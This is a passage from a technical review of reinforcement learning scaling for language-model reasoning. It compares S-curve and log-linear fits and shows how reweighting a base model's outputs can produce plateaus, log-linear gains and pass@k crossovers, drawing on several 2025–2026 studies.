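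*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The experiments held the number of problems per step at 32 and varied the number of attempts at each problem from 8 to 2,048. Runs with few attempts improved quickly and levelled off early, while runs with more attempts kept improving for longer, so the best number of attempts grew with the compute available. Extra attempts help most on problems that the model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, 512 attempts have about a 40% chance of including a correct answer, compared with 1.6% for 16 attempts.

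The benefit of more attempts per problem ended at about 512, and earlier on hard problems. The *IsoCompute Playbook* explains this as expected when one fixed model trains on one fixed set of problems, much as a larger network stops helping in ordinary machine learning when the data stay the same. Khatri and colleagues found no clear effect from the number of attempts, with ceilings between 0.585 and 0.610 for 8 to 32 attempts per problem, but they kept the total batch constant. The two results are consistent if the total number of answers per update matters more than how they are divided among problems.

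These findings complicate the view that reinforcement learning only draws out what pretraining put there, but they don't refute it. If the pretrained model set a hard limit and every recipe reached it, the seven variants would have similar ceilings, as they did. But a fixed set of training problems would also produce similar ceilings, and every variant trained on the same 52,000. The ScaleRL recipe permanently drops a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time, so fewer useful problems remain as the model improves. No run in the study gave a model new, harder problems after its performance levelled off, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

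They also suggest how a developer could get a long straight line from S-curves that each flatten. If each new recipe, batch size or problem set has a higher ceiling than the last, the best score across runs can keep rising with compute. The o1 and o3 charts may be examples of this.

### Gains on familiar problems that do not carry over

The ceilings above were all measured on problems from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues report that, on other tests, their small-batch runs stopped improving early even though the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising. Larger batches avoided this. Some of what the small-batch runs learned late in training was evidently specific to the collection, such as its typical question types. A smooth curve on held-out problems is therefore weaker evidence of new ability than the same curve on an unrelated test. The researchers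 say they did not try to fully characterise how the gains generalise.

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 63 models on over 50,000 mathematics problems. The models also improved on other mathematics tests, from primary-school word problems to the AIME. They barely improved on code and science questions, and the larger models got worse on logic puzzles. Little of what reinforcement learning added was general reasoning skill.

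### A power law in the error rate

Tan and colleagues varied the size of the model as well as the compute. They used seven models from the Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, and counted compute in arithmetic operations. Instead of the pass rate they plotted what they call the test loss, which is the share of 500 held-out problems that the model got wrong. The loss fell as a power of compute:

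log L = −k × log C + E

where L is the test loss, C is the compute, and k and E depend on the size of the model. They describe this as log-linear, but the straight line appears when the error rate, not the accuracy, is on a logarithmic axis. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. With k = 0.1, which is of the order they fitted, that fraction is about 21%. A model at 40% accuracy would go to 52%, then 62%, then 70%, gaining 12, 10 and 8 points.

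The law made useful predictions. Tan and colleagues estimated k for the 72-billion-parameter model using only the models up to 32 billion parameters, and the estimate closely matched the measured value. Early steps of a run also predicted the later ones. The same formula fitted Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, although these models were less accurate. The largest reached about 50%, compared with 59% for the largest Qwen model.

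They also report that larger models' error rates fall faster with compute, but that this advantage shrinks beyond 32 billion parameters. They call this shrinking advantage "saturation", and the term does not refer to a plateau in any one model's score.

The formula cannot reveal such a plateau because it is the power law that Khatri and colleagues rejected, which fixes the ceiling at 100%. It will fit any falling error rate to some extent, and it always forecasts a perfect score with unlimited compute. A close fit shows only that the model had not visibly levelled off within the range tested. That range was probably the early part of the curve, which Khatri and colleagues leave out of their fits, since the main runs appear to cover about one pass through the problems. The answers were also short, at roughly 700 to 1,400 tokens for the instruction-tuned models, compared with up to 12,000 tokens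 of reasoning in the ScaleRL runs.

In an earlier version of their paper (2025), Tan and colleagues also report that they trained models of each size "to convergence" and compared the final losses. The loss was probably still falling, but slowly enough to look as if it had stopped. If it really had stopped, the power law must have failed by then.

### Telling an S-curve from a straight line

We can use an example to work out how much compute it takes to distinguish the two shapes. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, B is 1 and Cmid is 10 units of compute. The S-curve is steepest at the midpoint, where its slope is 23 points per tenfold increase in compute. Someone who had seen only the middle of the curve would make a log-linear forecast that follows the tangent at that point.

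| Compute | S-curve | Straight line | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.6% | 17.0% | 6.7 |
| 3 | 29.2% | 28.0% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 0 |
| 30 | 50.0% | 51.0% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 56.4% | 63.0% | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 59.6% | 86.1% | 26.4 |

Over the tenfold range from 3 to 30, the line drawn at the midpoint and the curve differ by about a point at most, which is less than the margin of error in most experiments. A line fitted to the whole range instead would stay within about 0.3 points of the curve. Extended to a compute of 60, it would be off by only two points, but it would be off by five at 100 and by 23 at 1,000.

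Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base in two runs, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted a straight line and a log-sigmoid curve to the scores up to step 200 on five tests of mathematics, coding and planning, and the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute in GPU-hours.

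The scores of the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line. The run that included code flattened, and the S-curve fit its later scores better on the mathematics and planning tests and on the average of all five tests. On those measures, the straight line overestimated the scores by a growing margin.

These results are weak evidence about the long-run shape of either curve, because the fitted line and the fitted S-curve predict similar scores after the compute is doubled. On the 2024 AIME, the mathematics-only model scored 33.1% at step 200, and its fitted line rose by 13 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that slope, doubling the compute would bring the score to about 37%, while the fitted S-curve had a ceiling of 36.1%. The model made 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems, so chance alone could shift a score by up to about 1.6 points. Averaging several tests and many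 steps reduces this noise, but each condition had only one run, and Cheng and colleagues describe the individual trajectories as unstable.

The coding run's curve may have bent only because the run was further along it. By step 200 it had reached 46.2% on the 2024 AIME, well ahead of the other run. If both runs follow S-curves, the faster one should bend first, and the mathematics-only run might have flattened with more compute. Cheng and colleagues also prove that reweighting alone can produce both shapes over a limited range, so neither result alone favours the open-ended reading.

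Cheng and colleagues' fitted ceilings are unreliable when the data stop before the curve starts to flatten. For the mathematics-only run on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the fit gave a ceiling of 100% and put the midpoint at over a million GPU-hours, hundreds of times what the run used. For the other run on that test, fitting one set of scores gave a ceiling of 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in steps. They warn that their fitted ceilings (A) are not long-run limits on performance.

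In the example, the gap becomes much larger than the noise once compute reaches about ten times the midpoint, where the S-curve has made 91% of its gain. For other values of B, the corresponding point comes when (C / Cmid)^B is about 10. The 100,000 GPU-hour run had B = 1.7, which puts that point at about four times the midpoint, and the run went well beyond it.

OpenAI's chart of o1 and o3 may be a different case. A log-sigmoid curve that starts from zero, has a ceiling of 100% and passes through the two ends of that chart has a B of about 0.33. With B this small, the curve needs about 1,000 times the midpoint compute to make 91% of its gain, and it stays within about five points of the straight line over the whole 10,000-fold range. So even a very wide range can be too narrow to tell the two apart. An informative test has to run until the curve flattens or until the S-curve fitted earlier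 clearly no longer matches the scores. If the score keeps rising in a straight line, the test can rule out ceilings near the scores already reached, but not a higher one.

### The fitted ceiling and the base model's best-of-many score

None of these four groups compares the ceiling with the base model's best-of-many score, which is the upper limit under the elicitation reading. Khatri and colleagues do not report how many of their 1,000 held-out problems the starting model could solve given many attempts, so their ceiling of 0.645 could be far below that model's best-of-many score, close to it or above it.

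Cheng and colleagues report both quantities in different parts of their paper, which allows a rough comparison for the three mathematics tests.

| Test | Base model, pass@1 | Base model, pass@16 | Base model, pass@1,024 | Fitted ceiling, mathematics only | Fitted ceiling, mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 91.4% | 97.8% | 100% | 90.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 51.4% | 90.0% | 36.1% | 46.6% |
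| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 33.2% | 76.7% | 26.2% | 35.8% |

On both AIME tests, the fitted ceilings are far below the base model's pass@1,024 and closer to what it achieves in 4 to 16 attempts. Lucky guesses inflate pass@1,024, since 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. They add little to pass@16, and three of the four AIME ceilings are below that too. The exception on MATH500 means little because its fitted ceiling, 100%, was the highest the fitting procedure allowed. The ceilings and the pass@k figures also come from measurements with somewhat different sampling settings and answer lengths.

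Taken at face value, the AIME figures are consistent with the upper limit that the elicitation reading predicts, but they do not show that training has drawn out everything pretraining put there. A run can flatten long before it reaches the best-of-many score because it has run out of problems that still give a training signal. These ceilings also come from short runs, so a longer run might pass them.

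Khatri and colleagues could have made the comparison with modest compute. A thousand attempts at each of their 1,000 held-out problems would produce about as many answers as 1,300 standard training steps. At the rate of their early runs, that would take roughly 2,000 GPU-hours, about 2% of what their longest run used.

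## What reweighting alone can produce

Some short mathematics shows that reweighting, the mechanism behind the elicitation reading, can lift accuracy above the base model's best-of-many score and, under fairly ordinary conditions, produces a log-linear curve over several orders of magnitude. Measuring the best-of-many score therefore would not settle how much of a scaling curve comes from reweighting.

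### How training multiplies the odds

Take a single problem, and look for the model that does best on it when every departure from the base model carries a cost. The quantity to maximise is

expected reward − β × KL(new model, base model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the base model. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under the new model than under the base model. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, and the original form of GRPO includes this penalty.

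At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total. Adding probability to an answer y gains its reward, r(y), and costs β × log(new probability / base probability), plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Reward minus cost must therefore be equal for all answers, which gives

new probability of y = base probability of y × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, every correct answer gets the same factor, exp(1/β), and every wrong answer gets a factor of 1. Z cancels out of the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), so

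new odds = exp(1/β) × base odds

A β of 0.217 multiplies the odds by about 100, and a β of 0.1 by about 22,000. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, writes the same identity as a constant shift in the log odds.

Reweighting cannot raise the probability of an answer if the base model gives it exactly zero. Language models never assign an exact zero, so in principle a large enough factor can make any correct answer likely. In practice, training can only reinforce answers that the model samples. A factor of a billion would raise a one-in-a-billion answer to about 50%, but the model would need about a billion attempts to produce it once.

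GRPO's factor varies with the success rate because GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that if p is the current success rate on a problem, each round of training sets the odds of success to the base odds times exp(1 / (β√(p(1 − p)))), leaving aside a small constant that prevents division by zero. With β = 2, the factor is about 2.7 at a 50% success rate and about 150 at 1%. GRPO therefore raises the odds sharply on problems with rare successes, provided the attempts include one. Mroueh also proves that the success rate has a settling point above the base rate whenever the base rate is above zero. The proof assumes that each round finds the exact optimum and leaves out the clipping that limits single updates.

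Reweighting can also lower accuracy on some problems. Yang's general formula allows for training that also sharpens the base model, raising likely answers at the expense of unlikely ones. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, always with the same correct answer. On the first, all the failures are the same mistake. On the second, they are spread evenly over 90 different mistakes. One way to sharpen is to square every probability and rescale, which lowers accuracy on the first problem to 1.2% and raises it on the second to 53%. If reward then multiplies the odds of the correct answer by 5, accuracy ends at about 6% and 85%. Accuracy on two equally difficult problems can thus move in opposite directions without the model learning anything new, and Yang finds large differences of this kind in real models.

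### Why the best-of-many score is not a ceiling

Multiplying the base model's odds of a correct answer by k should do no better than pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If we draw answers from the base model one at a time, keep every correct answer but keep each wrong one with probability 1/k, and stop at the first answer kept, that answer has exactly k times the base odds of being correct. This procedure takes at most k draws on average, whereas best-of-k always has k draws available and fails only if all of them are wrong.

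The algebra confirms this. With a base success rate of p, best-of-k fails with probability (1 − p)^k, and the reweighted model fails with probability (1 − p) / (1 + (k − 1)p). Dividing the first expression by the second gives

(1 − p)^(k − 1) × (1 + (k − 1)p)

The left-hand factor is at most exp(−(k − 1)p) and the right-hand factor is at most exp((k − 1)p), so their product never exceeds 1. When p is much smaller than 1/k, both methods succeed with probability close to kp.

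| Base success rate | Accuracy with odds × 100 | Base model's pass@100 | Odds factor that matches pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | over 99.99% | about 340,000 |
| 1% | 50% | 63% | 171 |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 9.5% | 105 |

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) finds that picking the best of n answers is also close to optimal when rewards rank answers instead of marking them right or wrong. At the same KL divergence from the base model, this method beats the base model almost as often as the optimal reweighted model does.

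The inequality assumes that the odds factor equals the number of attempts, but the two are set separately. The researcher's sampling budget determines the 256 in pass@256, while training determines the odds factor. Suppose half the problems in a benchmark have a base success rate of 10% and the other half 0.1%. The base model's pass@256 is 61%. Multiplying the odds of success on each problem by 256 gives an accuracy of 58.5%, just under that score, but multiplying them by 10,000 gives 95%.

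When a trained model's accuracy passes its base model's best-of-256 score, training may have only reweighted the base model's outputs by a large factor. With a fixed penalty, that factor stops growing at exp(1/β), and the curve flattens at a level that depends on β as well as on the base model. A plateau can therefore reflect the training recipe even when training only reweights.

Researchers can calculate the effect of a given factor without any training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does this for graded rewards by sampling 8,192 responses to each prompt from the starting model and applying the exponential weights to them. With right-or-wrong rewards, the same method would give an accuracy for every factor, and researchers could check whether a single factor accounts for a trained model's results across a benchmark. The method misses correct answers that do not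 appear in the sample.

### A straight line from old abilities

Reweighting gives log-linear gains under two conditions. The base model's success rates must be spread evenly across orders of magnitude, with about as many problems between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%. The logarithm of the odds factor must also grow linearly with the logarithm of compute.

If a benchmark's base odds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to one to one, averaging the reweighted success rate over its problems gives the following accuracies.

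| Odds factor | Average accuracy | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | |
| 10 | 17.4% | 12.3 points |
| 100 | 33.4% | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 16.6 |
| 10,000 | 66.6% | 16.6 |
| 100,000 | 82.6% | 16.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 95.0% | 12.3 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.3% | 4.3 |

When reweighting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by k, the model mostly solves the problems with base odds above 1/k and mostly fails the rest. Each tenfold increase in k lets it solve most of the problems in the next lower order of magnitude of base odds, which here contains a sixth of all problems. Accuracy passes the base model's pass@256 (44% on this benchmark) at a k of about 450 and keeps rising at the same rate per tenfold increase.

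If the factor grew in proportion to compute, this benchmark would produce a curve much like OpenAI's chart of o1 and o3. The score in that chart rose by 62 points over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, and the score here rises by 65 points as the factor goes from 10 to 100,000. The match depends on the range of difficulty, since a narrower range gives a steeper line and a wider one a shallower line. Steady gains over four orders of magnitude are therefore compatible with a model that has acquired no new answers.

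Success rates seem to be spread roughly evenly across orders of magnitude on hard benchmarks, but not on easy ones. If they are evenly spread, the base model's pass@k should rise in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of k. In Cheng and colleagues' measurements of Qwen3-14B-Base, the score on the 2024 AIME rose by 10 to 19 points with every fourfold increase in attempts up to 1,024, with no clear sign of levelling off, although lucky guesses contributed to the gains at the end. On the easier MATH500, the last 64-fold increase added only about six points.

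On the AIME, the base model gained about 25 points per tenfold increase in attempts, and the mathematics-only training run gained 13 points per tenfold increase in compute. Pure reweighting would produce that second slope if the odds factor grew roughly as the square root of compute. Nobody measured the factor in that run, so this is only a consistency check.

A small change to the spread turns the straight line into a power law. Suppose that with each tenfold drop in success rate, the number of problems at that rate falls slightly, by a constant fraction. Yang shows that the base model's failure rate then falls as a power of the number of attempts, and that the same holds for a growing odds factor in place of more attempts. If the number of problems falls by about 21% at each step, every tenfold increase in the factor removes about 21% of the remaining errors. The law Tan and colleagues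 fitted to their 63 models has this form, so it does not require new abilities either.

### Why the factor might grow with compute

Cheng and colleagues' model of training gives the second condition some theoretical support. They treat reasoning as two stages, in which the language model picks a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. In a simplified version with one training problem and a small penalty, they derive that u, the probability of picking a strategy that works, grows with compute at a rate proportional to [u(1 − u)]².

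The rate is tiny both when working strategies are very rare, because the model seldom tries one, and when the model almost always uses them, because few failures remain to learn from. Under the equation, u rises from 10% to 50% after about 13 units of compute, 90% after 27, 99% after 121 and 99.9% after 1,026. Late in training, a tenfold increase in the odds takes roughly a tenfold increase in compute, as the log-linear argument requires.

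In the model, training on one problem also changes the odds of a strategy on other problems. Each pair of problems has an overlap, a number for how similarly the network treats them. When training multiplies a strategy's odds on the training problem by some factor, it multiplies them on a test problem by that factor raised to the power of the overlap. With an overlap of 0.5, a hundredfold change in the odds on the training problem becomes a tenfold change on the test problem. At an overlap of 1, even the small gain from raising a strategy's probability on a training problem from 99% to 99.9% multiplies its odds on a hard test problem by about ten.

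Real training may cut this process short. At a success rate of 99%, all 16 attempts in a group are correct 85% of the time, and such a group gives no signal. ScaleRL drops problems sooner, at 90%, and going from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds of success by only 81. Cheng and colleagues' general theorem offers a way around this limit, because the effects of all the training problems multiply. A large and varied set of related problems can keep raising the factor on a test problem after any one of them has stopped contributing, though every problem in a fixed set eventually stops.

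### Choosing among fixed strategies

The two-stage picture has an empirical basis. In *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Zou (2025) sorted models' solutions to number puzzles, long sums and competition mathematics into patterns, such as checking each step or checking only at the end. After reinforcement learning, the models used the more successful patterns more often. To test whether the models had also become better at carrying out each pattern, the researchers gave them the opening of a solution that followed it and let them finish. The success rate within a pattern sometimes hardly changed, most clearly on the number puzzles, but execution may have improved on other tasks.

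Cheng and colleagues let both stages learn and use the overlaps to work out what happens on problems outside the training set. Each training problem supports every strategy that works on it, weighted by that training problem's overlap with the new problem. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the trained model keeps only the strategies with the greatest total support, in the same proportions as the base model.

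Suppose that on a new problem the base model uses strategy A 2% of the time, B 1%, C 7% and D 90%. Only A and B work, and the model always carries them out without error, so it succeeds 3% of the time. If training favors A and C equally and above the others, the model ends up using only those two, in their original 2:7 ratio, and succeeds 22% of the time. If training favors A and B most, success reaches 100%. If it favors C alone, success falls to zero, even though C may have been an excellent strategy for the training problems.

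The number of problems solved in many attempts can therefore go either way while the list of strategies stays fixed. Cheng and colleagues prove a condition for each direction, on the assumption that a working strategy always leads to a correct answer. The conditions are easiest to read with numbers filled in, here for 1,024 attempts and a fifth of the benchmark:

- Pass@1,024 falls by more than 10 points if training removes every working strategy on at least 20% of the problems, and no more than 5% of the problems had a base success rate of 0.29% or less.
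- Pass@1,024 rises by more than 5 points if at least 20% of the problems had a base success rate of 0.024% or less, and no more than 5% still have a rate of 0.29% or less after training.

Both conditions concern problems with success rates near one in a thousand, which hardly affect ordinary accuracy. Accuracy can rise in both cases.

Two programming problems from their experiments show that training can lower or raise a model's success rate. One asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first. After training on mathematics and code, the model failed all 1,024 attempts because every program was too slow. On the other problem, about switching on lamps, the base model failed every attempt and the trained model succeeded in 74. This may not be a new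 ability, because 1,024 failures are compatible with a base success rate of up to 0.29%. Starting from that rate, multiplying the odds of success by 27 would be enough to produce the trained model's result.

The theory explains these cases after the fact more than it predicts them. Cheng and colleagues do not measure the overlaps between the lamp problem and the training problems, so they could have explained a loss of coverage on it just as easily. Their theorems show that coverage can increase without new strategies, but they provide no way to tell whether a particular gain happened that way.

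### How far the curve theorems reach

Cheng and colleagues also prove that, over a limited stretch of training, a straight line and a log-sigmoid curve both closely approximate the benchmark score in their model. If the probability of choosing a working strategy on the training problem goes from a to b over that stretch, the error of either approximation shrinks in proportion to (b − a)² as the stretch gets shorter. This explains why the two fits to their own runs were so hard to tell apart.

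The guarantee is limited in both accuracy and range. The main text gives error bounds below 1% for stretches of up to 30 points. In a less favourable example in an appendix, a stretch from 65% to 95%, the bound is 4.9 points for the log-sigmoid curve and 1.75 for the straight line. These stretches also cover only small increases in compute. By the paper's formula, with the appendix's starting probability of 10%, going from 30% to 60% takes only about 1.5 times as much compute, and going from 65% to 95% takes about 2.4 times as much. Scaling curves cover tenfold to 10,000-fold increases. Over those ranges, the curve's shape in this model depends mostly on how the difficulty of the test problems is distributed, as in the calculation with evenly spread odds.

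### What pretraining supplies

If reinforcement learning works by multiplying probabilities, much depends on the probabilities that pretraining leaves behind. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures these with a coverage profile, which compares the pretrained model with a reference source of good answers. The profile at N is the chance that an answer drawn from the source is at least N times likelier under the source than under the model. If the profile at 1,000 is 0.2, a fifth of answers drawn from the source are at least 1,000 times less likely under the model.

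They prove that a low coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work. With on the order of N attempts, the shortfall in success equals the profile at N, up to constant factors. Reweighting must multiply the probability of any answer counted in the profile at N by at least N to make it as common as in the source. For reinforcement learning itself, they write only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary" for methods such as GRPO.

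Their main theorem, the coverage principle, holds that ordinary next-token training improves coverage even though coverage is not its objective. An older style of argument bounds the attempts needed by exp(D / ε), where D is the KL divergence between the training data and the model over whole answers and ε is the tolerated shortfall. With D = 2, the bound is about 150 attempts for a shortfall of 0.4 and about 22,000 for 0.2. D also tends to grow with answer length, so the bound suggests that long solutions are out of reach. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, D grew in proportion to length, but coverage did not get worse and best-of-N sampling still succeeded.

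On the same task, coverage sometimes deteriorated during pretraining while D kept improving. A base model with a lower pretraining loss is not always the better starting point for reinforcement learning, so changing the base model may shift the scaling curve for reasons that pretraining loss does not capture. The theory assumes that successful answers to the task appear reasonably often in the pretraining data. This assumption fits the elicitation reading well for familiar kinds of problems, but it leaves open what happens on problems whose solutions nobody has written down.

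### More reliable steps, longer solutions

The calculations so far have assigned one probability to a whole answer. But a long solution is a chain of steps, and training can reweight the steps. If each step succeeds independently with the same probability, the chance of completing the chain is that probability raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
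|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.12% | 0.00000002% |
| 90% | 59% | 4.2% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 74% | 37% |

Raising a model's reliability on each step from 80% to 95% multiplies the odds of getting a step right by less than 5. On a 30-step problem, the same change raises the chance of a complete solution from 0.12% to 21%, which multiplies the odds by about 220. On a 100-step problem, the chance rises from two in ten billion to 0.6%. A model that would not have solved the problem in any feasible number of attempts would then almost certainly solve it within 1,024.

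The model can get there without practising on long problems. At 80% reliability per step, only about one in 51 groups of 16 attempts at a 30-step problem contains a correct solution. Five-step problems are solved a third of the time, so almost every group gives a useful signal. If the same steps occur in both, practice on the short problems improves performance on the long ones. At 95% reliability, about one group in 11 contains a correct solution even to the 100-step problem, and the model can then train on it directly.

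As with the model that learned to check its work, solving a problem for the first time need not mean the model has gained a new ability, because every step here was already its usual behaviour. Awkwardly for the elicitation reading, a model that only becomes more reliable at old steps can keep solving longer problems, since halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length it can manage. Its gains would run out only when there were no errors left to remove, and reaching that point may take a great deal of compute.

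The assumption that steps are independent is weak because errors cluster. A model that misunderstands a concept will get every step that depends on it wrong, in every attempt. If one step in a problem has a success rate near zero, the success rate for the whole problem stays near zero, even if training raises the other steps to 99%.

### What the models assume away

None of these models lets training create a step or strategy that the base model lacked, which is the possibility that matters most to the open-ended reading. Cheng and colleagues assume a finite list of strategies, each with some probability from the start. They also assume that the training problems do not overlap, and they hold fixed the features that determine how similar two problems are to the network. A real network's features change during training, so a problem that once seemed unrelated to the training set may come to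 resemble it. The scaling theorems also freeze the execution stage and use a single training problem. The dynamics follow the exact average reward, so training cannot stall from a batch that contains no correct answer.

Given these omissions, the results show that reweighting can produce log-linear gains, plateaus, accuracy above the best-of-many score and wider coverage, but they don't show that it did so in any real model. None of these observations alone is evidence of new abilities, but a process that also taught new steps could give the same curves.

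The claim that reinforcement learning "only reweights" also needs a limit on the reweighting to mean anything. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so any trained model can be described as a reweighting of any other, even an untrained network that outputs noise, if each answer can have its own factor. The limit could be a single factor for all correct answers, or a maximum size. Researchers could make the claim testable by reporting the factor that each success implies. For instance, if a model goes from no successes in 1,024 attempts to a 90% success rate, the odds must have risen more than 3,000-fold, and by far more if the base rate was well below the 0.29% that those failures allow.

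## Comparing the trained model with many attempts by the base model

The calculations above show how far reweighting could go, but not how far real training runs have gone. To find out, researchers sample a base model and its RL-trained version hundreds of times on the same problems and check whether their pass@k curves cross. Yue and colleagues published the first broad comparison of this kind in 2025, and much of the later dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities concerns their curves.

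### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues took most of their trained models from public projects. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion against their trained versions on six benchmarks, from primary-school word problems to the 2024 AIME. They added two pairs of coding models and one pair that solves mathematics problems containing pictures. Each model made 128 attempts at every problem on most of the mathematics benchmarks, and 1,024 on two competition exams.

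To estimate pass@k from n saved answers, c of them correct, the researchers computed the chance that k answers drawn at random from the n include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One set of saved answers is therefore enough to compute the whole curve, which is convenient but causes problems later.

The trained models solved more problems than the base models with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Two trained models known for their strength on the AIME started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on that exam, and the base models still overtook them.

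Lists of the solved problems show the same thing. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. After training, more problems had success rates near 100% and fewer had rates of 10% or 20%, but more had a rate of zero.

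Yue and colleagues suggest that the base model's habits both help and limit the training. These habits steer the model towards sensible answers, which can earn rewards, but answers very different from what the base model would usually write are mostly nonsense and earn nothing.

However, the starting models in the coding and vision tests had already learned to follow instructions after pretraining, and one had also learned to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Because those tests compare two stages of later training, a crossover in them gives little evidence about what pretraining supplied.

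### Watching both scores during training

Most of these comparisons use one finished model. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues tracked both scores during training, which is closer to a scaling curve. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training step | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
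|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy rose throughout training, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, slowly fell. By step 450, the model could no longer solve about 5% of the new problems in 256 attempts, a net loss of roughly 43 problems.

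Part of this decline may come from the small training set. Each step used 128 problems, so 450 steps amount to about 29 passes through the 2,000 problems, with eight attempts per problem in each pass. R1-Zero made fewer than two passes through its training questions. The accuracy figures also suggest overtraining, because between steps 150 and 450 the model gained 16 points on its training problems and only three on new ones. The decline might be smaller with more training problems.

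Two variations on the experiment also point to the training recipe. With 32 attempts per problem instead of eight, pass@128 was higher, although the researchers could run only 220 steps. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the base model left accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is odd if the drop in pass@128 comes from drifting too far from the base model.

### The gap as a test of the plateau

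Yue and colleagues turned the comparison into a single number, the sampling efficiency gap:

gap = base model's pass@256 − trained model's pass@1

Comparing the trained model with many attempts by the base model directly tests whether improvement plateaus. If reinforcement learning only draws out abilities from pretraining, the base model's lead with many attempts should shrink to zero, whereas if improvement is open-ended, the trained model should overtake it.

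Training the same model with six algorithms left gaps of 41 to 45 points on the new competition problems and 21 to 23 points on the easier MATH500. The choice of algorithm evidently mattered little, and no run came close to the point where the two readings differ.

In the 450-step run, the gap on new problems fell from 59 points to 41, mostly in the first 150 steps. After that, accuracy rose by about seven points per tenfold increase in steps. At that rate, closing the gap would take about six more tenfold increases. Three measurements from one run are too few for a forecast, but they show accuracy levelling off far below the base model's best-of-many score. As with the fitted AIME ceilings in the compute sweeps, a shortage of useful problems is a more likely cause than a limit set by the base model, since accuracy on the training problems was still rising fast.

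The gap also depends on the arbitrary choice of 256 attempts. In Cheng and colleagues' measurements of Qwen3-14B-Base, pass@k on the 2024 AIME rose from 76% at 256 attempts to 90% at 1,024. The version they trained on mathematics and code reached 44% in one attempt, so the gap is 32 points at 256 attempts and 46 at 1,024. Even a negative gap would not show that training added new abilities, since reweighting alone can produce one.

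### Are the base model's late successes real solutions?

Lucky guesses inflate pass@k on the AIME, and they help the base model more than the trained one. A base model that guesses hundreds of different answers to a problem has hundreds of chances to hit the right number by accident, while a trained model that keeps repeating the same guess has only one.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore count an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They argue that reinforcement learning does improve the reasoning, and that the crossover is partly due to how researchers score attempts. Cheng and colleagues accept that the stricter score can change which model appears to cover more problems.

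Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read a sample of solutions by hand, from problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts.

| Test | Base model: problems solved | With at least one sound solution | Trained model: problems solved | With at least one sound solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-school word problems | 25 | 24 | 25 | 23 |
| AIME 2024, without guessable problems | 7 | 5 (one unclear) | 6 | 4 |
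| Problems with pictures | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

For the AIME row, they first asked the base model to answer without reasoning and dropped the problems it sometimes got right, which left 18 of the 30. The curves still crossed on those 18.

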